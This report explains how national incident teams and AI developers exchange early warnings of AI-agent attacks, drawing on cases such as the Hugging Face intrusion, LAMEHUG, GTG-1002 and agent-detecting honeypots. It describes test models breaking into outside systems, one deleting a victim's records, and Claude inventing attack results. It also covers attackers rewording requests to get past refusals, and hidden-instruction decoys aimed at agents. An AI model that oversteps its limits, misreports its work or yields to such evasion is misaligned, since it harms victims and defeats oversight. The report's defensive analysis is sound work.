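# How national cyber incident teams and AI developers share early warning of attacks carried out by AI agents

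## What do national CSIRTs do, and what is early warning?

A national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) is the public team that receives reports of cyber incidents in a country, helps the victims and issues alerts. An early warning is information that reaches a possible victim in time to prevent or limit an attack. For most of their history, CSIRTs have warned about attacks that people carried out by hand or with fairly simple automated tools. Since 2025, some attackers have handed much of the work to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. The companies that develop these models can sometimes see part of an attack in their own records before any victim notices it, so CSIRTs have a new reason to talk to them.

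### From a first report to a public alert

The first public teams looked after only government networks. According to *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021), a guide from the Dutch research organization TNO, governments began to realize around 2005 that this was too narrow, and the large cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 reinforced that view. Most countries now have a national team. Some teams are called CERTs (computer emergency response teams), and in some countries the CSIRT may be part of a national cybersecurity center, as the handbook *Enabling the Sustainability and Success of a National Computer Security Incident Response* notes. *Article 10, NIS 2 Directive*, part of the EU's main cybersecurity statute, requires each member state to designate or establish at least one CSIRT, which may be part of a larger authority.

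The work usually starts when a victim, or an outsider who has noticed something odd, contacts the team. Staff check that the incident is real, judge how urgent it is and help the victim get the intruder out. They also look for features the case shares with others, such as the same method of entry or the same remote internet address. If other organizations seem to be at risk, the team contacts those it can identify and can use a public alert to reach the rest.

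European law describes much the same job. *The Tasks of a CSIRT under NIS 1 and NIS 2* (2023), from the Luxembourg research project EnCaViBS, lists the team's tasks: it monitors and analyzes threats at national level, sends early warnings and alerts to the organizations that the directive covers, and, on request, helps them monitor their own networks in near real time. The NIS 2 directive also uses "early warning" for the first notice that a victim must send to the authorities within 24 hours. That notice protects other organizations only after a team uses it to warn them.

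Five teams matter most for attacks by AI agents:

- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, does this work for the United States as a civilian agency.
- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.
- JPCERT/CC is an independent nonprofit that coordinates incident response in Japan.
- CERT-EU serves the EU's own institutions and has no country.
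- CERT-UA is Ukraine's government team.

National CSIRTs can have heavy caseloads. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, RUSI's account of a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, reports more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, or about four a week. State actors were probably behind three quarters of them.

A company's own security team, often working from a security operations center (SOC), watches one network in depth and answers to one employer. A national team can see into few of those networks and depends on what people choose or are required to tell it. Police forces want to identify and prosecute the attacker, which can be a reason to keep quiet while they watch a suspect, whereas a CSIRT wants the vulnerability fixed. In practice the roles overlap, and the FBI regularly publishes technical alerts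 like those a CSIRT would issue. Intelligence agencies collect information in secret, mainly for their own government, and protect their sources. The NCSC falls between a CSIRT and an intelligence agency. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* describes assessments that combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public material. The classified intelligence helps the agency learn more, but presumably makes some of its findings harder to publish.

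Companies in one sector, such as banking, join an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) to exchange threat information among themselves. Through it, a bank can learn about a recent attack on a competitor without the competitor having to disclose it publicly. An ISAC mainly serves its members and has no general duty to the public. *Team types within the context of services frameworks* distinguishes CSIRTs, ISACs, SOCs and the product security teams that handle flaws in what a company sells. The staff who look for criminals among an AI developer's customers don't fit neatly into any of these types, which is one reason their place in the warning system is still unsettled.

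### What an AI agent adds to an attack

A language model on its own only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent with software that gives it a goal, then repeatedly runs the command it proposes, feeds back the result and prompts it for the next step. An agentic offensive framework is software that supplies this loop for hacking. It connects a language model to tools for scanning, breaking in and copying data, so the model can carry out an attack in many steps. Many such frameworks began as aids for red teaming, the mock attacks that organizations commission against themselves.

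An attack framework is separate from the model it uses. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, the security engineer Julien Vehent (2026) describes ARTEX, the framework that drew most attention in late 2026, as a layer that "simply drives whichever LLM you point it at". The attacker's choice of model determines who can see the attack. If the attacker rents a model from its developer, the requests pass through the developer's systems. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot see how people use it. Vehent concludes that closing accounts no longer works as a control once attackers run such models on their own machines. Egan and Nie (2026) point out in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* that a well-resourced attacker can also modify the model to strip away its guardrails.

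*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that agent frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale. A forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years now turns up in minutes. But the NCSC had not seen the frameworks exploit any new kind of weakness, and their tools were ones a typical attacker could already get.

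Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expect a deeper change, in which defenders can no longer stop every copy of an attack with one patch or shared signature. That can work against a conventional worm because it runs the same playbook on every machine it infects, but an agent may adapt at each step. Their May report is largely a forecast. In November, the NCSC described incidents it had seen and found the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, though it cautioned that later ones may be built to be stealthier. The loss of detectability is therefore still mostly a prospect, but attacks have already become faster. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) mentions intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

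### Campaign warnings and capability warnings

The NCSC published two blog posts a week apart that show the two main kinds of warning. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published on November 24, is a campaign warning, which covers attacks already under way. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents, and the post named the frameworks involved.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), dated December 1, is a capability warning, meaning it reports that models can now do something the agency expects attackers to use. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prompted it. AISI had built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed. The fastest run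 took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. The NCSC cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

A campaign warning gives recipients traces to look for, but a capability warning comes before any attack has left traces, so recipients can only prepare. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), from the news site KBY Technologies, summarizes the NCSC's advice as taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there and patching the rest within hours. A capability warning gives recipients time to do this. AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects open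 models to reach comparable skill during 2027.

The timing is also the least reliable part of such a warning. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert about AI and cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes its key line: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise that it dated from September, so anyone who dismissed the alert that month did so just as attacks were increasing. It is less clear whether the Five Eyes foresaw this rise, because their alert was about frontier AI and the NCSC attributed the rise largely to frameworks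 combined with cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

### What a warning contains

Technical warnings carry two kinds of information, indicators of compromise and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). An indicator of compromise is a trace of an attack that others can search for, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents). TTPs describe how an attacker works. For example, the FBI's alert describes attackers who had stolen cloud credentials and sent "dry run" requests, which test whether an action would be allowed without performing it.

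Indicators are quick to use, because a computer can search old logs for an address in minutes, but they go stale. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, which contained an instruction for a language model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. A fingerprint of that file would be out of date before most teams had read the warning. TTPs stay useful for longer, but a skilled person has to turn them into a search that suits the recipient's systems.

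Warnings also carry a label that shows how widely the recipient may share them. The labels usually come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, the international association of response teams. RED is for named recipients only. AMBER allows limited sharing on a need-to-know basis, and AMBER+STRICT keeps the information inside the recipient's organization. According to the encyclopedia entry *Traffic light protocol*, GREEN information may circulate within a community but not on the public internet, while CLEAR information may go anywhere. The FBI's alert was TLP:CLEAR. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get explicit permission from the source before sharing more widely than the label allows. If an AI developer sends a CSIRT an AMBER warning, the CSIRT cannot publish it without the developer's permission.

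### Why warnings come late, and whom they can still save

Five things have to happen before a warning helps anybody. Someone must detect the attack and then verify it, since a false alarm wastes the recipients' time and makes them slower to believe the next warning. Whoever holds the information needs clearance to share it, which can mean asking the source, the lawyers or both. Egan and Nie describe companies that fear liability or regulatory action if they come forward. The warning must then reach the right person, who has to act on it by searching logs, blocking an address or patching a system.

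Detecting an attack can take up all the time available for warning others. Egan and Nie cite an average of eight months for an organization to identify and contain a data breach, which is longer than many campaigns last. But a warning can come from the first victim to notice the attack, or from an AI developer that notices it sooner.

An example shows how the delays play out. All its numbers are invented. An intrusion takes three hours from first contact to stolen data. The campaign lasts ten weeks, and the attackers start on one new victim every 24 hours, which makes 70 victims. The warning takes four days to have any effect, divided as follows:

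| Stage | Hours needed | Hours since the first intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 30 |
| Verification | 24 | 54 |
| Clearance to share | 24 | 78 |
| Transmission | 2 | 80 |
| Action by the recipient | 16 | 96 |

The first victim has lost its data by hour 3, more than a day before anyone notices, so improving the later stages could not have saved it. The attacks that begin at hours 24, 48 and 72 also succeed. The fifth begins at hour 96, just as the recipients finish acting, so the warning can save at most 66 of the 70 victims, or 94%. If attacks are spread evenly over a campaign of length *L* and the total delay is *D*, a warning can save at most 1 − *D*/*L* of the victims.

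Lead time is the time between the arrival of a warning and the attack it warns of. Here the warning arrives at hour 80, so the fifth victim has a lead time of 16 hours and the last has almost 66 days. A warning helps only recipients whose lead time is at least as long as the time they need to act. In a long campaign, the delays worth shortening are the ones that last weeks. If every recipient took two weeks to patch instead of 16 hours, the number who could act in time would fall from 66 to 52. If clearance took 30 days instead of one, it would fall to 37. Cutting clearance from one day to nothing would save only one more victim.

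The figure of 66 is an upper limit, because it assumes that the warning reaches every future victim, that they all act on it and that the measures work. Attackers can also read a public alert and change their methods.

The assumption of an even spread is the weakest, because agents can work on many targets at once. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount that in the campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025, attackers used its Claude Code agent against around thirty organizations at the same time. If the hypothetical attackers hit half of their 70 victims in the first four days, the same warning could save at most 35. If they hit all 70 on the first day, it could save none, and only a capability warning sent before the campaign began would have helped.

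## What can AI developers and CSIRTs each see of an attack?

An AI developer's records of an attack start with the attacker's account with the developer, while a national CSIRT's usually start with a report from a victim. The company that rents out the attacker's servers and the victim's own security staff hold other parts of the evidence. A useful warning often depends on combining these records, which so far has mostly happened late or by luck.

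### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose a criminal rents a commercial model, installs an attack framework on a rented cloud server and gives the framework the name of a mid-sized company as its target. The model proposes each command, such as a scan of the company's web servers, as a tool call, which is a structured request that the framework carries out from the cloud server. The model's developer receives a copy of each command and of whatever output the framework returns, although its own computers never connect to the victim. The developer can also run safety classifiers, which are models that score this traffic for signs of misuse.

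The table sets out what each party could find in its own records if it looked.

| Step | AI developer | Cloud host | Victim | National CSIRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Account, payment details, login address | Customer details, a new server | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reconnaissance | Prompts naming the target, tool calls for scans, scan results, classifier alerts | Outgoing connections to many addresses | Scans, among hundreds of others | Scans, if its sensors cover those addresses |
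| Breaking in | Exploit code, output that looks like a successful login | A connection to the victim | An unusual login or a crash | Usually nothing |
| Moving through the network | Machine names and passwords in the returned output | A long-lived control connection | Odd logins, new accounts, security alerts | Nothing, unless the victim calls |
| Data theft | Commands that copy files, perhaps extracts from them | A large incoming transfer | A large outgoing transfer | Nothing, unless the victim calls |
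| Afterwards | An account that falls silent | Complaints, perhaps a police request | Missing data or a ransom note | The victim's report, logs and malware samples |

The developer could in principle act during reconnaissance, before the company has lost anything. The CSIRT gets most of its information after the theft, but it can compare the case with reports from other victims, including victims of attackers who used a different model or none. Mittelsteadt and colleagues make the same distinction between model and cloud providers, who see activity when the attacker uses their services, and network operators, who see it when it reaches their networks.

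### Why neither side sees enough

The developer's first difficulty is telling a criminal from a hired tester. Companies pay testers to attack them, and a tester's prompts and commands can be identical to a criminal's, so a classifier can detect hacking but not whether the company permitted it. That permission is in a contract that the developer has never seen and that a criminal can forge.

The developer also can't easily confirm that a break-in succeeded, because everything it knows about the target comes through the attacker's framework. Output that looks like a successful login may come from a practice network or a decoy, or the model may have misread it. The developer could confirm or rule out a break-in from the victim's logs, but to get them it has to contact a company that may not know it was targeted.

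A CSIRT, by contrast, can see the commands in the victim's logs but not the prompts that produced them. Speed is only weak evidence of an AI agent, because ordinary scripts are fast too. In February 2026 Egan and Nie wrote that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model as DeepSeek only because the attacker had accidentally exposed the agent's session logs and configuration files.

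In July 2026, the evidence about one intrusion was split between two companies for about a week. The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets. According to Elastic Security Labs, the agent got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and moved to internal computer clusters. It worked from short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and ran its control channels through public web services. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Its account, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, traces them to logs the agent left on a code sandbox. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, including 7,677 on July 11.

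Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack run from end to end by an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know whose agent it was when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agent was running on OpenAI models that the company was testing. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows how slowly OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the disclosure on July 16, evidently without suspecting its own models. On July 19 it identified an attack on Artifactory, its internal store of software packages, and began revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face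 to revoke some Hugging Face credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

A handful of stolen credentials linked the two investigations after a public description of the attack had failed to do so. OpenAI also had advantages that a developer would usually lack, because it was running the models itself and had no customer to identify.

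### Attacks that leave the developer with little or nothing

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer has no evidence of the attack, so the first column of the table is empty. Defenders have only the evidence from the victim and from the cloud host, if there is one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall such a model after publishing it, and that licenses forbidding misuse are hard to enforce. They write that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges this problem and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release. Those safeguards may reduce misuse, but they don't give a CSIRT anyone to contact during an attack.

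When an attacker uses resold access, the developer can see the prompts but not who sent them. A reseller buys access in its own name and passes on requests from many customers, so the developer sees one account and one set of payment details. Closing that account cuts off the attacker and every legitimate customer. Some attackers don't need to buy access at all. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes two free services, Pollinations.ai, which accepts basic requests without a login, and Duck.ai, which offers several commercial models through a browser with no account.

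Other people look for unprotected model servers. Stevens (2026) repeatedly found the question *How many states are there in the United States?*, which is also the paper's title, in the logs of a honeypot, a decoy system set up to be attacked. Whoever sent it was checking for a working model, probably to use it. *The Coding-Agent Trap*, from SANS ISC, describes another decoy that was offered to third parties as a "free" model. It then received a real session from somebody's coding agent, including the session history and the contents of working directories. When access is passed on in this way, the person who can read the prompts may be unknown to both the user and the developer.

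An attacker can also divide the work among several models, so that each developer sees only tasks that look harmless. In an experiment cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Jones and colleagues split the writing of malicious code between Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 70B. They succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models separately. Real attackers have also combined models. In a campaign against the Mexican government, they used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In another campaign, attackers used DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude to assess vulnerabilities and run the attack tools.

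In the DeepSeek case, the closed model did the hardest and most incriminating steps, so its developer still had a fair chance of noticing. Splitting an attack across models hides more from developers as open-weight models improve, because attackers can then run the incriminating steps on a model that nobody monitors and send a commercial model only the innocuous ones.

### LAMEHUG and what a CSIRT could pass on

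Open-weight models do not always run on private machines. An early example is LAMEHUG, malware that obtained its commands from a language model while it was running, which Ukraine's government team, CERT-UA, found in July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the team received the first reports on July 10, about emails from compromised accounts that impersonated ministry officials. CERT-UA published its alert, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), on July 17. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that the team linked the attacks, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

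A victim who opened the attachment started a Python program disguised as a document or an image tool. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, the program then sent requests through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned one-line Windows commands for listing system information and collecting documents from particular folders. LAMEHUG ran the commands, gathered the results in one folder and sent them to the attackers' servers. This was a primitive use of AI, closer to a script that uses a model to fill in some commands than to an agent that picks its next target.

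Calling a model during the attack also gained the attackers very little. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* points out that the people behind this and similar malware could have generated the commands beforehand, tested them and packed them into the file. Calling the model instead made the malware less reliable and probably created a log at the AI service. Investigators would have had to ask Hugging Face, whose API carried the requests, for that log, because Alibaba, which developed the model, would not have had it.

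Neither side could have reconstructed the campaign alone. The victims' computers held the malware and traces of the commands. Splunk's *Analytics Story* recommends looking for a run of system-information commands followed by bulk copying into the folder that LAMEHUG used. Network traffic is a less dependable guide, since, as Akamai warns, malware can hide its requests among the ordinary ones that employees send to AI services. Hugging Face, for its part, would have seen requests for Windows commands, which plenty of system administrators send. A CSIRT with a sample of the malware could have told it which of those requests mattered:

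| What the CSIRT could send | What the host could do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts, decoded from the malware | Search its logs for every request that contained them |
| The name of the model and the dates of the attacks | Limit the search to a manageable size |
| Internet addresses of known victims | Check that the matching requests came from infected machines and not from researchers testing a sample |
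| Any access token found in the malware | Identify the account behind it and revoke the token |

The most valuable part of the exchange would be the developer's reply, listing other addresses that had sent the same prompts. Each might be an infected computer whose owner had not noticed. The CSIRT could warn those owners directly, days before a public alert reached them, if one ever did.

The token is the least certain item in LAMEHUG's case. Intezer notes that Splunk reported no embedded credentials, and that nobody has established whether the malware carried a token or registered one as it ran. Other malware does carry embedded credentials. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search of a year's files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files, that found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different API keys. Revoking such a key can disable the malware that depends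 on it. But Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* notes that most of the samples were harmless programs whose developers had leaked their keys by mistake, so a CSIRT that forwarded every key would send the host mostly false alarms. The researchers therefore also searched the files for suspicious prompts, because a key found with a malicious prompt is much stronger evidence than a key alone.

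### What honeypots have measured

Honeypots let defenders look for AI agents without waiting for a victim or developer to report an attack. No legitimate user has reason to log in to one, so every visit is suspicious. But most visitors are simple automated programs, and the agents are hard to pick out.

The longest-running public attempt comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) started from Cowrie, a decoy that imitates a server open to remote login over SSH. They placed copies at ten internet addresses in various countries and gave some of them tempting domain names. They hid messages addressed to language models in the login banner, system files and the output of common commands. One was an instruction to run the meaningless command "cat8193" before continuing with the task.

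A simple program cannot interpret such text, but a person might play along out of curiosity, so Reworr and Volkov added a timing test. Their test agents, built on GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read a message and type a reply. They counted a visitor that obeyed the message as a potential agent, and one that also answered quickly as a confirmed agent.

| Period | Attempts recorded | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
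|---|---|---|---|
| First three months or so, to January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not given separately |
| To December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| To early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The December figures come from the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and the latest ones from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. By early 2026 the honeypot had detected about one potential agent per 1.5 million attempts, and the last four million or more attempts had added none. Even 14 may overstate the number of separate attackers, because the dashboard shows that those 14 attempts came from only seven internet addresses, two of which are close neighbors.

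Reworr and Volkov caution that they watched a small part of the internet and one kind of service, so their figures can't show how rare agents were in attacks generally. LAMEHUG, for example, arrived by email and would never have reached a decoy SSH server. The tests may also have become less reliable. A model that reasons at length before each command could miss the 1.7-second limit, and newer models often refuse hidden instructions. Pasquini and colleagues found such instructions generally unreliable against frontier models like Claude Opus 5, and an agent that notices one also learns that it is in a decoy. The figures are best read as a minimum for the part of the internet they cover, and they end well before the rise in agent-driven attacks that the NCSC dated from September 2026.

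Decoy websites may attract different visitors. A summary on daily.dev describes one that caught an apparent agent within hours. The visitor sent 58 requests in 19 minutes through the anonymity network Tor, found fake passwords in comments in the page's code and changed its approach partway through. This behavior suggests an AI agent, but it is a single case. Much larger counts can overstate agent activity. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days, but its decoys imitated exposed AI servers, so the count measures interest in attacking AI systems or using them without permission, whether or not the visitors were AI agents.

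Pasquini and colleagues, who include one of the designers of Palisade's honeypot, have since built decoys that identify the model behind an agent without using hidden instructions. One imitates a service that hands out credentials. To get them, the agent must state which model it runs on, as though the connection required it, and then justify the request in writing. Agents often lie about the model or enter something plausible. In one run, an agent using Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names in 123 attempts, not counting variant spellings, and gave its real one once. The researchers therefore discard retired models and obvious placeholders and take the first name that remains, which was correct in 89% of runs. If no usable name remains, they compare the agent's writing with samples from known models, because each model has habits of wording that persist even when its operator has told it to give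 a false name.

The combined method picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. However, the researchers tested it on their own agents, and comparing writing styles works only for models they have already sampled. Attackers can also check whether a target is a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognized open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed what to look for, compared with 19% without the list.

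If the decoy identifies a commercial model, the CSIRT would know which developer to contact. The developer's logs should contain the text that the agent typed into the decoy, so the CSIRT can send that text to the developer, who can search for it and find the account. If the model is open-weight, the CSIRT still has to find out who is running it.

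## What did developers do when attacks ran on their own models?

When an attacker uses a commercial model, the developer has the prompts and can close the account. Anthropic was in this position in two large campaigns, one by a group it links to the Chinese state and one against the Mexican government. Then, in the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that models being tested had broken into other organizations' systems. In these cases there was no attacker's account to close, and the developers had to tell the victims that the attack had come from a test.

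### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it labeled GTG-1002, using its Claude Code agent against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had roughly thirty targets and got into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, and their framework split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the first attack, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed.

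Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified "affected entities as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published its report on November 13, about two months after detection. Anthropic does not name the authorities or their countries. It is also unclear whether it contacted all thirty targets or only those whose systems the group had entered. A company that the agent had only scanned would also have wanted to know, since the group could return with a different model.

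Closing the accounts could not end the intrusions. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations, and a team with working credentials no longer needs Claude. Only the victim can lock that team out, so notifying the organizations that had already been breached was more important for their security than banning the accounts.

For everyone else, the November report was a weak warning. It describes how the framework was organized but contains no indicators of compromise, so a CSIRT had nothing to search for in old logs. Anthropic may have left them out partly because the group relied on ordinary open-source tools, whose fingerprints would also match legitimate testers. The addresses of the group's servers would still have been useful, and publishing them would not have alerted the attackers, because the bans had already shown them that Anthropic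 had detected them. Anthropic may have shared such details privately. The report also gives no evidence for attributing the campaign to China, and a CSIRT would want to check that evidence before using the attribution to guess whom the group might attack next.

The report's best-known figure, that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, is similarly hard to interpret because Anthropic does not define a unit of work. Anthropic bases the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. In its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes, and for two to six hours while a person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured in time, the human share in these examples was between about 1% and 14%, somewhat below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Counting requests would probably make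 the human share even smaller, while counting important decisions would make it much larger, because people approved each move to active exploitation and chose what to steal. The figure supports the claim that a few operators could attack many targets at once, but it can't serve as a baseline for judging whether a later attack was more automated.

Claude also frequently overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. This slowed the attackers, who had to check its results. It must also have complicated the notices to affected companies, since a developer that forwarded every success claimed in its logs would have alarmed some companies that had not been breached.

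### The attack on the Mexican government

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, uncovered the second campaign. A single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government organizations from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The victims included the national tax authority and the electoral institute.

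In January the attacker also got into the network of Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Gambit brought in Dragos, an industrial security company, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. A Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that Claude had quickly identified the systems that run physical equipment and begun working out plausible routes to them, although nobody had given it background on such systems.

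Anthropic seems to have learned of the campaign from Gambit. According to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, in that order. The timing is less certain. Cyber Security News dates Gambit's discovery to late February, when the campaign was already over and a ban was too late to protect anyone's data, so it is hard to see what activity Anthropic still had to disrupt. Either Gambit contacted Anthropic earlier or the attacker had kept using the accounts. It is also unclear when OpenAI learned that its own model had been used.

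Anthropic's logs should have contained many warning signs. Claude at first told the user that the requests looked malicious, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* adds that Claude refused to delete logs or hide traces until the attacker reworded the requests, posing as a researcher in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Only a developer can see this pattern of refusals followed by rewording. When Claude stopped answering some requests, the attacker turned to ChatGPT.

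All this began about six weeks after Anthropic announced better classifiers and prototype systems for detecting autonomous attacks early. GTG-1002 may have been easier to spot because it sent several requests a second at its peak and worked on many targets at once. If so, developers are better placed to catch large automated campaigns than to catch one patient person using an agent.

The first public reports appeared on February 25, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026). Gambit held back its full report until April 10 to give the affected organizations more time to respond. That is a good reason to publish late, provided the victims already know about the breach.

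### Tests that attacked outsiders

Developers test how well their models can hack by giving them practice targets, usually with the normal safeguards switched off. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of such a test, and OpenAI had several chances to stop it. On May 26, an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet when it shouldn't have, according to OpenAI's technical report. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory, the internal package store, and shut it down. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

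On July 6, OpenAI reported the software flaw behind the July 5 compromise to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Security teams have reported flaws to vendors this way for decades, and it helps every other Artifactory customer. OpenAI had no equally practiced routine for an agent attacking systems outside its test, and its incident leaders did not realize at the time how significant the agents' behavior was. It is now writing a protocol for who decides to stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected parties. It also believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

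Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Willison's timeline dates that contact to July 16. When the two companies compared notes on July 20, they discovered that a hostname found in Hugging Face's investigation belonged to OpenAI's Artifactory server. If Hugging Face already had the hostname on July 17, sharing it then could have let OpenAI recognize its server three days sooner.

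OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that OpenAI's models were probably involved in the incident, and announced this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Other notices took longer. In a July 28 update, the company said that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the owners of such services.

Hugging Face, the victim, first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. A national CSIRT that relies on commercial models would benefit from arranging such access in advance.

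OpenAI's announcement served as a warning to its competitors. Two days later, on July 23, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behavior and stopped all its hacking tests. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic notified Irregular and sent notices to the three organizations on July 27, then published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic also gave indicators to PyPI, the public library of Python software,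 where one model had uploaded a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed it on September 9, by which time Anthropic had notified everyone affected. Anthropic also corrected its July account, which had described the incidents as mainly operational failures in which the models believed that real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and that it should not have inferred their beliefs from their own statements. The September account adds that one model deleted a victim's records. Early notices are still worth sending, but recipients should expect corrections and check for damage that the notice doesn't mention.

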